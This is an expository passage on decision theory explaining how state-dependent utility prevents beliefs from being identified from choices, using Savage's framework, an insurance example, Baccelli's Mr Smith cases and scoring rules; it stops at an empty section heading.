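# Actual Utility and the Identification of Beliefs from Choice

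## Acts, states, beliefs and utilities

In decision theory, an agent's actual utility is the measure of her values that, combined with her actual beliefs, reproduces her choices. Tsakas (2025) proposed this definition in *Belief identification by proxy*, but the problem behind it is much older. Someone choosing under uncertainty must consider both how likely she thinks each possibility is and how much she cares about what she would get if it came true. Other people can't observe either quantity directly, so economists, statisticians and philosophers have tried to infer both from people's choices. But choices depend on the product of the two. A woman who spends little to protect herself against an event may think it improbable, or she may have little use for the money she would receive if it happened. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

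### The wife's problem

Tsakas adapts an example that Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded much of the modern theory, discussed by letter with the mathematician Robert Aumann. A man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition that has left him completely paralysed, and it is unclear whether he will recover within the year. His wife, the agent, can buy an insurance policy for $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

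The example has two *states*, which are mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out. In state 1 he recovers, and in state 2 he stays paralysed. An *act* is an option that assigns a *consequence* to each state, so each row of the following table is an act and each cell is a consequence.

| | He recovers (state 1) | He stays paralysed (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | −$10,000 | +$90,000 |
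| Do not buy | $0 | $0 |

This vocabulary comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954), which defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. Two states are a crude description of anyone's year. Savage accepted such "small worlds" because nobody can plan a whole life at once against every contingency, and he conceded that he had no general rule for choosing a good small world.

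An act is any assignment of consequences to states, whether or not the wife could buy it, and the theory assumes that she can rank all acts. In its standard form, the theory also assumes that her choice does not affect which state occurs, so buying the policy does not make her husband any more or less likely to walk.

Savage used "consequence" to mean anything that may happen to the person, and suggested "states of the person" as another name. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise requires outcomes to specify everything that matters to the agent. Sums of money do not meet this requirement in the example, because having $90,000 and a healthy husband is different from having $90,000 and a paralysed one.

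### Expected utility

The usual model of choice under uncertainty is *subjective expected utility* (SEU). The agent has a belief μ, which assigns each state a probability, and a utility function u, which assigns each consequence a number. She ranks acts by the sum, over states, of probability times utility. With two states, the value of an act f is

μ(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + μ(s₂) × u(f(s₂)),

where f(s₁) is what f yields in state 1 and f(s₂) what it yields in state 2.

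Suppose the wife gives her husband a 0.8 chance of recovery, and her utility for money is the amount in thousands of dollars. Buying the policy then has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 90 = 10. Not buying has an expected utility of 0, so she buys. If she put the chance of recovery at 0.95, the policy's expected utility would be −9.5 + 4.5 = −5 and she would decline. At 0.9 the two terms cancel and she is indifferent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the word "expected" is a little unfortunate, since it means only a probability-weighted average. The wife should not expect to end the year $10,000 up, because she will be either $10,000 down or $90,000 up.

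That calculation used one utility function for both states. Tsakas starts from the more general formula, which lets utility vary with the state, with u₁ applying if the husband recovers and u₂ if he does not. In the simplest version, u₁(q) = γ₁q and u₂(q) = γ₂q for a sum of money q, where the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ measure what an extra dollar is worth to her in each state. The calculation set both to 1. Nothing in the story justifies this, and Tsakas supposes that she values extra money more if her husband is well enough to share in it.

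### Why bets

The formula derives choices from beliefs and utilities. To identify a belief, the analyst works in reverse, starting from observed choices and trying to show that only one belief is compatible with them.

Bets seem a natural way to measure beliefs, and an insurance policy is a bet. If the wife would pay at most $10,000 for a policy that returns $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed, the ratio of stake to prize is 0.1, which seems to be her probability that he will. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1931, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, who defined a person's probability as such a betting quotient. Both also showed why these quotients can be called probabilities. Suppose the wife would also pay $95,000 for a ticket worth $100,000 if he recovers. If she bought both the policy and the ticket, she would pay $105,000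 and get back $100,000 whatever happens. A person avoids sure losses like this exactly when her quotients obey the rules of probability, which here means that they add up to 1.

Savage considered simply asking a person which event she thinks more probable, but he disliked this method. Many people doubt that "more probable to me than" has a clear meaning prior to any analysis, and even if it does, a verbal answer has no evident bearing on what the person will do when something is at stake. Savage preferred what he called behavioural interrogation. Suppose a man has taken two eggs from his icebox, and we want to know which he thinks more likely to be good. We ask him to pick one and promise him a dollar if it turns out good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for fresh ones in any event. If he picks the brown egg, then in Savage's view it is fair to say that he thinks it more likely to be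 good than the white one. The exchange matters because it gives the man two good eggs whatever happens, so he has no reason to want the dollar more in one case than in another.

Betting quotients treat money as if it were utility, a weakness that was plain from the start. A rich man and a poor man with the same opinion may pay different prices for the same ticket. (Ramsey's essay offered a way around this, using events he called ethically neutral because the agent does not care about them for their own sake.) John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1947 work on game theory, took probabilities as given, as with a fair roulette wheel, and derived utility from a person's choices among gambles. Each method thus needs the other's output as its input. Savage set out to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices alone.

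### Representation theorems

The result he proved is a *representation theorem*. Such a theorem begins with an agent's ranking of acts and a list of conditions, or axioms, on that ranking. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, distinguishes its two parts, an existence claim and a uniqueness claim. The existence claim is that if the ranking satisfies the axioms, then there is a probability and a utility function whose expected utilities put the acts in the same order. Such a pair is called a *representation* of the ranking. The uniqueness claim concerns how many such pairs there are. Existence alone would let us model the wife as an expected-utility maximizer, but we need uniqueness to infer anything definite about her opinion of her husband's chances.

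Savage's axioms are roughly as follows. The agent can rank all acts consistently. If two acts have the same consequences on some event, her preference between them depends only on what they yield elsewhere (the "sure-thing principle"). If she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it after learning that some event has occurred. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. She is not indifferent among all consequences. Some events are fine-grained enough to serve as a measuring scale. The last axiom is a technical condition for acts with infinitely many consequences.

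The third of these, which Savage labelled P3, matters most for what follows. Savage worried about a shopper choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that there was no water nearby, which appears to violate P3. Savage replied that the real consequence is a refreshing swim with friends, rather than owning a suit, and that her liking for such a swim does not depend on the venue. This reply works less well in the wife's case. One can redescribe her consequences as, for example, "$90,000 and a healthy husband", but Savage defines preference between consequences by means of constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. She would then have to rank an act that leaves her with a healthy husband in the state in which he is paralysed. Keeping to sums of money avoids that absurdity, and she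 then satisfies P3 because she prefers more money to less in both states.

Savage derived numerical probabilities from choices between gambles. Suppose the wife considers a coin fair, and so regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally likely. She can choose to win a prize if her husband stays paralysed, or to win the same prize if the coin produces one of a given set of sequences. The set grows by one sequence at a time until she switches to the coin. If she switches at 103 sequences, her probability that he stays paralysed lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or roughly 0.1. More tosses narrow the interval, and Savage proved that the procedure converges on a single number for every event. He could then use these probabilities to construct utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

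In its standard form, the uniqueness claim is that the probability is unique and the utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The latter means that one may multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, but make no other change. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. In the wife's table the utilities were −10, 0 and 90. Adding 10 and dividing by 100 turns them into 0, 0.1 and 1. With the probability of recovery at 0.8, the policy is worth 0.2 and declining it 0.1, so she still buys it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but ratios between differences are not. On either scale, the step from no change to the payout is nine times the step from losing the premium to no change.

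There is no more freedom than this because the wife finds exactly one chance of gaining $90,000, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise, as good as no change. That chance is 0.1, so every utility function that represents her must place "no change" one tenth of the way from the bottom consequence to the top one. Once someone has picked numbers for the bottom and the top, the agent's preferences determine the rest.

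In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and Aumann found a shorter way to identify an agent's probabilities. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes it as using objective probabilities as a yardstick. Savage had to derive his measuring scale from the agent's own preferences, whereas Anscombe and Aumann included a roulette wheel with known odds in the model from the start. In their model, each state, such as a particular horse winning a race, yields a ticket in a roulette lottery, and the lottery determines the prize. The agent's probability for a state is the chance p at which she is indifferent between two offers: the best prize if that state occurs and the worst otherwise, or the best prize with chance p on the wheel and the worst otherwise.

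The modern version of their theorem, essentially due to Peter Fishburn, needs only five axioms. The agent ranks all acts consistently. Her preferences have no sudden jumps. Mixing each of two acts with a third, at the same odds, does not change how she ranks them. If one act gives her something at least as good as another does in every state, she ranks it at least as high. She is not indifferent among all acts. A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it has an expected-utility representation with a single utility function for all states. The uniqueness clause is the same as Savage's.

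Both theorems assume a complete ranking of acts, which is far more data than anyone has, since a real choice reveals only the most preferred option. Savage gives the example of a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once we have promised him the swim, it is too late to find out whether he prefers the shower to the beer. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested having him rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever of the two he ranked higher. Devices like this help with missing data, but not with the problem of state-dependent utility, which, as Tsakas stresses, would remain even if we knew the agent's entire ranking.

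### Two uses for a belief

How much any of this matters depends on what the analyst wants the belief for.

One purpose is to predict more choices of the same kind. Suppose we find that the wife is indifferent about paying $10,000 for $100,000 of cover, and we model her with a probability of 0.1 for paralysis and utility proportional to money. We can then predict that she would accept the same cover at $9,000, refuse it at $11,000, and be indifferent about half the cover at half the price. If her choices have this form, the predictions will be right whether or not she thinks the probability is 0.1. According to Tsakas, the early theorists wanted to make predictions of this sort and to give subjective probability a well-founded definition, and neither aim required them to find out what anyone actually believed. Savage hoped that his notion of probability would agree with ordinary usage, but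 wanted readers to judge it "by the contribution it makes to the theory of decision".

The other purpose is to use the number outside the insurance problem. A psychologist may want to know whether people overestimate the chances of what they hope for, and may compare the wife's probability with the doctors'. A travel company may want to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. A small investor may adopt a large fund's forecast as his own. Each of these users needs the belief the agent really holds, her *actual belief*, rather than a bookkeeping device. Suppose the doctors put the chance of paralysis at 0.3 and the wife's insurance choices yield 0.1. The psychologist will be inclined to report wishful thinking, but the wife may agree with the doctors and just have less use for money in a year when her husband is paralysed.

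The theorems seem to rule that out because they deliver a unique probability, but it is unique only among representations that use the same utility function in every state. Baccelli describes the hope that choices would reveal beliefs as a promise on which this whole tradition rests, and the uniqueness claim as what seemed to fulfil it. Yet a woman to whom a dollar is worth twice as much if her husband recovers can satisfy every axiom. The man with the eggs was going to get fresh ones whichever way his bet came out, but nobody can promise the wife that her husband will recover whatever the outcome of her bet. It is therefore an open question whether the theorem's unique probability represents her beliefs.

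## Why choices among bets fit many pairs of belief and utility

If utility can vary with the state, a few lines of algebra convert any pair of belief and utility that represents an agent's choices into infinitely many other pairs that represent the same choices, each with a different belief.

### Rescaling a representation

Suppose that a belief μ and a utility function u, which may differ between states, represent the wife's ranking of acts, and that μ gives both states a positive probability. Take any other belief μ′ that also gives both states a positive probability. Then define a new utility function for each state s by multiplying the old one by the ratio of the two probabilities:

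u′ₛ = (μ(s) / μ′(s)) × uₛ.

If the new belief makes a state half as likely, whatever she might receive in that state counts for twice as much. The contribution of state s to the expected utility of an act f is now

μ′(s) × u′ₛ(f(s)) = μ′(s) × (μ(s) / μ′(s)) × uₛ(f(s)) = μ(s) × uₛ(f(s)).

The new probability cancels, leaving what state s contributed before. The same happens in every state, so each act's expected utility, which is the sum over states, is unchanged. The pair (μ′, u′) therefore ranks all acts just as (μ, u) does, and no number of observed choices can distinguish the two pairs.

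Savage's theory has infinitely many states, but the same argument applies. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) gives the construction, which is to choose any positive, bounded function on the states, divide the utilities by it, multiply the probabilities by it, and rescale the probabilities to total 1.

Tsakas states the result in a slightly more general form, in which we may also multiply all the new utilities by the same positive number and add a constant to each state's utility function. The constants can differ between states. Adding them changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so the order of the acts stays the same.

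Because of these constants, preferring one state to another does not by itself distort a bet. We could represent the wife's strong preference for her husband's recovery by adding a million to u₁, but she would enjoy that million in state 1 whether or not she had bought the policy, so it does not affect her choice. We would misread her beliefs from her bets only if an extra dollar were worth more to her in one state than in the other, in which case she has *stakes* in which state occurs. Theorists who design auctions and similar mechanisms usually assume that a bidder's utility for money is separate from the part of her utility that depends on her rivals' private information. Under that assumption, as Tsakas notes, ordinary bets can measure her beliefs about her rivals even though she cares what that information is.

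### The insurance example

Recall that the wife's utility for a sum q is γ₁q if her husband recovers and γ₂q if he stays paralysed. Suppose we observe that she is indifferent between buying the policy and not buying it. Not buying has an expected utility of 0, so buying must too. In thousands of dollars,

μ(s₁) × γ₁ × (−10) + μ(s₂) × γ₂ × 90 = 0,

and rearranging gives

μ(s₂) / μ(s₁) = γ₁ / (9γ₂).

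This is one equation with two unknowns, the odds she gives to paralysis and the relative value of a dollar in the two states, so the belief we infer depends on the relative value we assume. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states (γ₁ = γ₂), the odds of paralysis are 1 to 9 and her belief in recovery is 0.9. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the odds of paralysis are 9 to 1 and her belief in recovery is 0.1.

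| Her probability of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he stays paralysed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 81 |

The doctors we imagined earlier put the chance of paralysis at 0.3. The wife agrees with them if a dollar is worth a little under four times as much to her when her husband is well as when he is paralysed. If she expects to pay for nursing care, money could instead be worth about twice as much to her when he stays paralysed. In that case, she is even more confident of his recovery than the standard reading of her choices implies.

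Observing more of her bets on her husband's health would not distinguish between the pairs. In one row, her belief in recovery is 0.9 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 1. In another, her belief is 0.1, with γ₁ = 9 and γ₂ = 1/9. If the insurer lowers the premium to $9,000, the policy yields a loss of 9 or a gain of 91, and its expected utility is −8.1 + 9.1 = 1 under both pairs. At a premium of $11,000, it is −9.9 + 8.9 = −1 under both. With utility proportional to money, her entire ranking of acts depends only on the ratio of μ(s₂)γ₂ to μ(s₁)γ₁, and her first indifference already shows that this ratio is 1/9.

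Outside knowledge about how people value money does narrow the range. A reader may fairly object, for example, that nobody values money 81 times as much in one state as in another. If we were sure that a dollar is worth between half and four times as much to her when her husband recovers as when he does not, her belief in recovery would have to lie between about 0.69 and 0.95. But we could not have learned those limits on the dollar's value from her bets.

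### State-independent preferences and state-independent utility

Savage's axioms include conditions that seem to rule out stakes. According to Tsakas, many people think these conditions solve the problem, partly because two different ideas have similar names. *State-independent preferences* are a testable property of choices. They guarantee that at least one representation uses the same utility function in every state. *State-independent utility* is the further assumption that this representation is the correct one.

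Savage's postulates P3 and P4 concern preferences. Under P3, learning that an event has occurred does not change which of two consequences the agent prefers, unless the event is *null*, meaning that she is indifferent to what she receives if it occurs. Under P4, the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on.

The wife who gives recovery a probability of 0.1 and values a dollar 81 times as much if her husband recovers prefers more money to less in both states, as P3 requires. A prize of q dollars is worth 0.1 × 81q = 8.1q to her if she stakes it on recovery, and 0.9q if she stakes it on paralysis. She chooses recovery whatever the size of the prize, as P4 requires. She passes both tests, so an analyst who relies on them will conclude that she is 90% confident that he will recover.

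Her choices would violate P4 if the value of money in one state relative to the other changed with the amount. P4 can't rule out a constant ratio, because such a ratio affects her choices in the same way as a probability. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli 2017) states this point mathematically: given Savage's other postulates, P4 amounts to requiring that the utility functions of different states be positive affine transformations of one another, but not that they be equal.

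Tsakas also describes cases in which the tests fail. Suppose the wife's utility is q² if her husband recovers and q if he does not, with q in thousands of dollars, so that she seeks risk only when he is healthy. If her probability of recovery is 0.05, she would rather stake $10,000 on paralysis (0.95 × 10 = 9.5, against 0.05 × 100 = 5) but $100,000 on recovery (0.05 × 10,000 = 500, against 0.95 × 100 = 95). No single utility function can represent both choices. The same problem can arise if her utility is quadratic in both states but she already holds another insurance policy that the analyst does not know about.

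In these cases the analyst at least finds out that something is wrong. When a representation with one utility function does exist, it is natural to adopt it, and Tsakas thinks applied researchers did so once they became interested in what people actually believe. Karni had already objected to this step. In *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), he called state-independent utility a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply. In his 2008 paper, he stated the convention as the rule that constant acts are constant-utility acts. An act that gives the wife $50,000 in both states is constant in dollars. The dispute is over whether it is also constant in value, and no choice she makes among acts could refute either answer.

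Baccelli argues that economists cannot defend the convention in the usual way, as an assumption that is not quite true but makes a theory much easier to work with. State-dependent and state-independent utilities can fit the same choices perfectly, so the convention is not an approximation to the data. He calls it a "metaphysical commitment of sorts". Economics as a whole does not depend on it either, since insurance economists routinely let the utility of money vary with a person's health.

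Ramsey's ethically neutral events do not solve this problem. Baccelli (2019) considers two definitions of such an event. The first, stated in terms of choices, is that an event is neutral if the agent is always indifferent to swapping what she gets if it occurs with what she gets if it doesn't. Ramsey's followers give such an event a probability of 1/2, but her choices fit equally well with a probability of 1/3 if a dollar is worth twice as much to her when the event occurs. The second definition, Ramsey's own, is that the agent is indifferent to whether the event occurs. This is meant to ensure that a prize has the same utility for her either way, but betting can't show that the condition holds, because a bettor chooses what she receives in each state, not the state itself.

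### Two currencies

Treating a fixed sum of money as having a fixed value, unless we have some reason not to, can give two different answers for the same person. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example of this in 1990. Baccelli describes a version with two states, which we can put in terms of dollars and euros.

Suppose that next month one euro will buy either one dollar or two. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the euro is worth one dollar and a ticket that pays $100 if it is worth two. Within each state, she values money in proportion to the amount. An analyst who works in dollars and assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states concludes that she gives each state a probability of 1/2.

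A second analyst offers her tickets in euros. A €100 ticket that pays if the euro is worth two dollars pays the equivalent of $200. A ticket that pays if the euro is worth one dollar must pay €200 to match it, so she is indifferent between these two tickets. The second analyst assumes that a euro has the same utility in both states and concludes that she gives probability 1/3 to the euro being worth one dollar and 2/3 to its being worth two.

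Her choices satisfy the axioms in either currency, and each analyst can cite a theorem that the probability is unique. Their probabilities differ because of the analysts' assumptions, not because she changed her mind between the two interviews or made a mistake. One analyst assumes that a dollar has the same utility in every state, and the other assumes this of a euro. These assumptions cannot both be true when the exchange rate depends on the state.

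Her choices among the tickets are the same whichever currency is stable. If the euro rises because the dollar has lost half its purchasing power, the euro is the better standard and 1/3 is the more plausible reading of her belief. If the dollar buys as much as ever and the euro buys twice as much, 1/2 is more plausible. If both currencies change in value, or if she needs purchasing power more in one state than in the other, her belief may be neither number, though her choices are still the same.

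### Mr Smith's four reactions

In the wife's problem and the currency example, the utilities in the two states differ only by a constant factor. Utility can depend on the state in other ways, and some of these can be detected from choices. Baccelli distinguishes four kinds of case using a story in which Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his opinion of her chances before she decides whether to have it, and she asks a decision theorist to infer that opinion from his bets.

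Baccelli stipulates what Mr Smith believes, then checks whether Savage's method recovers it. If Mrs Smith lives, his utility for x dollars is x. If she dies, it takes one of four forms.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars | His belief that she will survive | Postulate that fails | What Savage's method yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
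| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | P3 | A ranking with her death below an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | None | A probability of 1 that she survives |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | None | A probability of 2/3 that she survives |

The cautious husband would lose his taste for risk without his wife's support. Suppose he can bet on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can occur only if she lives, such as the operation succeeding and a certain ball being drawn from an urn. If the prize is $100, this bet has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while a bet on her death with the same prize has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is only $9, the expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, and he bets on her death. Since his choice of event depends on the prize, P4 fails, and we cannot infer from his bets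 which event he thinks is more likely.

This husband is not irrational. Baccelli stresses that P4 is a condition for a certain method of measurement to work, and that it requires a person to have the same attitude to risk whatever happens. De Finetti could measure the beliefs only of people who were neutral towards risk. Savage allowed any attitude to risk, provided that a person's attitude did not vary with what happened.

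The ascetic husband would give up all worldly concerns and would rather have less money than more. Before the operation he still prefers a larger guaranteed sum, because x dollars for certain are worth (2/3)x − (1/3)x = x/3 to him. If his wife dies, however, this preference reverses, and P3 fails. Surprisingly, P4 holds. Suppose he receives x dollars if some event occurs and a smaller sum y if it does not. The expected utility of this bet works out as

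y/3 + (x − y) × (probability that the event occurs and she lives − probability that it occurs and she dies).

The difference in probabilities does not depend on x or y, so he ranks events in the same order whatever the prizes are. But that order is useless as a guide to likelihood. The difference is 0 for an impossible event and −1/3 for his wife's death, so he would rather bet on the impossible event than on her death.

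Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, associate P3 with "ordinal" state independence, meaning that consequences are ranked the same way in every state, and P4 with "cardinal" state independence, meaning that the relative sizes of the differences between them are also the same. Baccelli points out that these labels suggest that anyone who satisfies P4 must also satisfy P3, whereas the ascetic husband satisfies P4 but violates P3. Wakker and Zank avoid such cases by assuming that people always prefer more money to less.

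The devastated husband would not care about money, or anything else, if his wife died. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. But because he is indifferent to what he receives if she dies, her death is a null event, and Savage's theory assigns every null event a probability of zero. Mrs Smith would therefore conclude that her husband regards the operation as perfectly safe, when he thinks it as likely to kill her as to cure her.

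Baccelli distinguishes two kinds of null event. An event is *cognitively* null if the agent assigns it zero probability, and *conatively* null if she thinks it possible but nothing she could receive would matter to her if it happened. In both cases she pays nothing for a bet on the event. In his example, a political expert expects a certain candidate to win an election but considers that outcome such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Someone who copied her bets would therefore back the wrong candidate.

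We could exclude the problem by requiring that the agent care about her payoff on every event she considers possible, but we can't state that requirement in Savage's axioms because it refers to her beliefs. We also can't forbid null events, because Savage's theory has infinitely many states and each state by itself is null.

If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. The weight of a dollar in his choices is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 if she lives and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if she dies. Savage's method assumes equal utilities, so it treats these weights as proportional to probabilities. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 2/3 and 1/3. Mrs Smith would think that her husband rates her chances at two in three, and might agree to an operation that he thinks she has only an even chance of surviving. A different Mr Smith, who believed she had a two-thirds chance and expected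 to enjoy money just as much if she died, would place the same bets.

Much of the research on state-dependent utility starts from people like the cautious husband, whose choices violate an axiom. The devastated and downhearted husbands are harder to deal with because their choices violate none. Baccelli concludes that when a ranking satisfies all of Savage's postulates, we can safely infer only that the agent gives a positive probability to every event that is not null. We can't infer that she thinks one event more likely than another. Even the safe inference doesn't depend on P3 or P4, so those two postulates don't help us discover what someone believes.

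Savage's answer, which he also gave Aumann in a letter, was to redescribe the consequences, as he did with the picnic, so that they include the outcome of the operation. This creates impossible acts, and Baccelli objects that it also removes state-dependent utility by definition. P3 and P4 are supposed to be conditions that a person might violate, but under this redescription neither the cautious nor the ascetic husband could violate them.

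### Doing without the division

Some theorists accept that choices do not separate belief from utility. Wakker and Zank argue that only the products of probability and utility are meaningful. They replace each state's probability and utility with a single value function Vₛ, and the agent ranks each act f by the sum of Vₛ(f(s)) over the states. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem of this type for a finite number of states in 1960. Wakker and Zank extended it to Savage's infinitely many states when consequences are sums of money. Their axioms amount to Savage's without P4.

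The cautious husband fits this model. His value for x dollars is x/2 if his wife lives and √x/2 if she dies, and these two functions predict all his bets on the operation. The model can also handle new information. If the agent learns that certain states are impossible, we drop their terms from the sum. Ordinary Bayesian updating would also divide the remaining probabilities by the same number, but that does not change how the agent ranks the acts. Wakker and Zank conclude that updating relies on the sure-thing principle, and that prior probabilities are convenient for it but not essential.

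This position is attractive to anyone who wants only to predict choices, since it avoids a distinction that the data do not support. But it does not help Mrs Smith, who wants to know what her husband believes rather than how he would bet. Baccelli rejects it as a solution because it replaces the goal of identifying beliefs with that of predicting behaviour.

### Scoring rules

Psychologists and experimental economists often ask a person to state a probability and pay her according to how accurate it turns out to be, using a formula called a *scoring rule*. They rarely try to reconstruct her whole ranking of acts. Scoring rules may seem to avoid the problem, since she reports her belief directly and has a financial reason to be honest.

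The most popular version is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed amount minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. Suppose we ask the wife for her probability r that her husband will recover, and pay her 100 − 100(1 − r)² dollars if he does and 100 − 100r² dollars if he does not. A report of 0.9 earns $99 if he recovers and $19 if he stays paralysed, while a report of 0.1 earns $19 and $99. Tsakas shows that reporting what she believes is best for a risk-neutral person only if she has no stakes in the outcome. Researchers widely accept the claim without that condition.

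The expected utility of reporting r is

μ(s₁)γ₁ × [100 − 100(1 − r)²] + μ(s₂)γ₂ × [100 − 100r²].

To find the best report, we set the derivative with respect to r equal to zero. This gives μ(s₁)γ₁(1 − r) = μ(s₂)γ₂r, or

r / (1 − r) = (μ(s₁) / μ(s₂)) × (γ₁ / γ₂).

The odds she reports are her actual odds multiplied by the relative value of a dollar in the two states. If γ₁ = γ₂, she reports her belief. If her belief in recovery is 0.1, her actual odds are 1 to 9. If a dollar is also worth 81 times as much when he recovers, she reports odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

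With γ₁ = 81 and γ₂ = 1, the honest report of 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.1 × 81 × 19 + 0.9 × 99 = 243, while a report of 0.9 has an expected utility of 0.1 × 81 × 99 + 0.9 × 19 = 819. She reports 0.9 because that report moves money into the state where she values it more, not because she is deceiving herself about her husband's chances.

The scoring rule gives 0.9, the same number we got from the insurance policy by assuming equal utilities, because it also offers her a menu of acts. Each possible report pays her one sum if her husband recovers and another if he does not, so it is an act in the sense defined earlier. Her answer is therefore another choice that fits many pairs of belief and utility. In the same way, the downhearted Mr Smith would report 2/3.

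Other mechanisms are designed for people who are not neutral towards risk. *Binarized* scoring rules, for example, pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so the curvature of a person's utility for money no longer matters. But the prize may be worth more to the wife if her husband recovers. Her report then follows the same formula as before, with γ₁ and γ₂ standing for the value of the prize in each state.

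In the method of *matching probabilities*, researchers use Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel to find the chance p at which the wife would as soon bet on the wheel as on her husband's recovery. A bet on his recovery gives her the prize only in state 1, where it is worth γ₁. A bet on the wheel may give it to her in either state. She is indifferent when

μ(s₁)γ₁ = p × [μ(s₁)γ₁ + μ(s₂)γ₂].

With a belief of 0.1 and a ratio of 81, this becomes 8.1 = 9p, so p is again 0.9. The wheel's objective odds do not make the prize equally valuable in both states.

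The problem also affects experts whose stakes are purely financial. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) analyzes lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and finds that an expert's reported probabilities can depend on whatever else she stands to gain or lose from the events in question. An investor may report a high probability for a crash because the reward would arrive when the rest of her portfolio had collapsed. The curvature of her utility does matter here. If her utility were proportional to money by the same factor in every state, the portfolio would only add a constant to her utility in each state, and her report would be accurate.

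Paying people more does not generally solve the problem. In the wife's case, doubling every reward and penalty doubles both sides of her calculation, so she still reports 0.9. Tsakas knows of only a handful of mechanisms designed for people with stakes in the outcome, and they use data beyond ordinary choices. Some assume a limit to how much utility money can provide in each state. These come closer to the actual belief as the payments grow without bound, so an accurate answer requires either an enormous budget or hypothetical money.

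## What would make one pair the agent's actual belief and utility

The insurance policy, the scoring rule and the roulette wheel all give 0.9 as the wife's probability that her husband will recover. They would give the same result if her probability were 0.9 and she valued money equally in both states, or if her probability were 0.1 and she valued a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers. If one of these pairs is her actual belief and utility, something other than her choices among bets must make it so. Theorists disagree about what that could be, and some doubt that anything does.

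### Belief by convention

One answer, which Tsakas calls the classical view, is that 0.9 is her belief by definition. On this view, a theory of choice should define belief in terms of the agent's ranking of acts, because that ranking is all we can observe. By Savage's theorem, all representations that use the same utility function in every state share exactly one probability. No choice among acts could show this probability to be wrong. The conventionalist concludes that there is no fact for it to be wrong about, and that we may as well call it her belief.

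The story of Mr Smith began as a challenge to Savage on this point. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, described a man who loves his wife so much that life without her would hardly be worth living. She needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet either on her survival or on a fair coin toss to win $100. In the extreme case, money would be worthless to him if she died. If p is his probability that she lives, and each dollar is worth one unit to him if she does, a bet on her survival is worth 100p. A bet on the coin is worth 50p, because he enjoys the prize only if he wins the toss and she also lives. He will therefore bet on her survival even if he thinks she has only one chance in a thousand. Aumann argued that the example contains no consequences in Savage's sense, because nothing the man could win has the same value in both states.

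The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in 1987, together with Savage's reply. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but, as Tsakas quotes him, was willing to "live with it until something better comes along". In the meantime he defended redescribing the consequences, even if that meant considering a case where the wife dies in the medical sense but returns to her husband in good health. He granted that Aumann might find it grotesque to say that one would not mind being hanged if it did not harm one's health or reputation, but he thought such language useful for separating an event from what is bad about it.

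Savage's admission fits poorly with the view that belief is whatever the theorem assigns. On that view, the man's belief would be whatever his bets implied, and there would be no problem to live with. Savage seems to have thought that the theorem's probability could misrepresent the man's belief, though a remark in a letter is weak evidence of his considered view.

Defenders of the convention want to define belief by choice because choices are observable. But they select 0.9 rather than 0.1 by the rule that utility is the same in every state, and Baccelli quotes Karni as saying that this rule has no implications for choice. So the principle that only choices count does not support the convention. Applied strictly, the principle supports saying that the wife has no particular belief about her husband's recovery, beyond not ruling out either state.

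In the earlier currency example, switching from dollars to euros made one of two equally probable states twice as probable as the other. If the choice of unit can change whether one event counts as more likely than another, "she thinks this event more likely than that one" is not a statement about her alone. A conventionalist can reply that all measurement involves some convention, and that nobody thinks lengths are unreal because somebody had to decide how long a metre is. But the choice between metres and feet is different, because it never changes which of two tables is longer.

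The convention also has strange results for people whose choices no single utility function can represent. The cautious Mr Smith would have no belief at all about his wife's operation, although the only unusual thing about him is that her death would make him careful with money. One can consistently accept this and treat "belief" as a technical term for a component of a certain kind of model. That suits someone who wants to predict bets, although Baccelli notes, citing Karni, that the state-independent pair can mispredict behaviour in some strategic settings that unfold over time. Treating belief this way does not help Mrs Smith, who wants to know what her husband actually believes.

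### Belief as a fact about the agent

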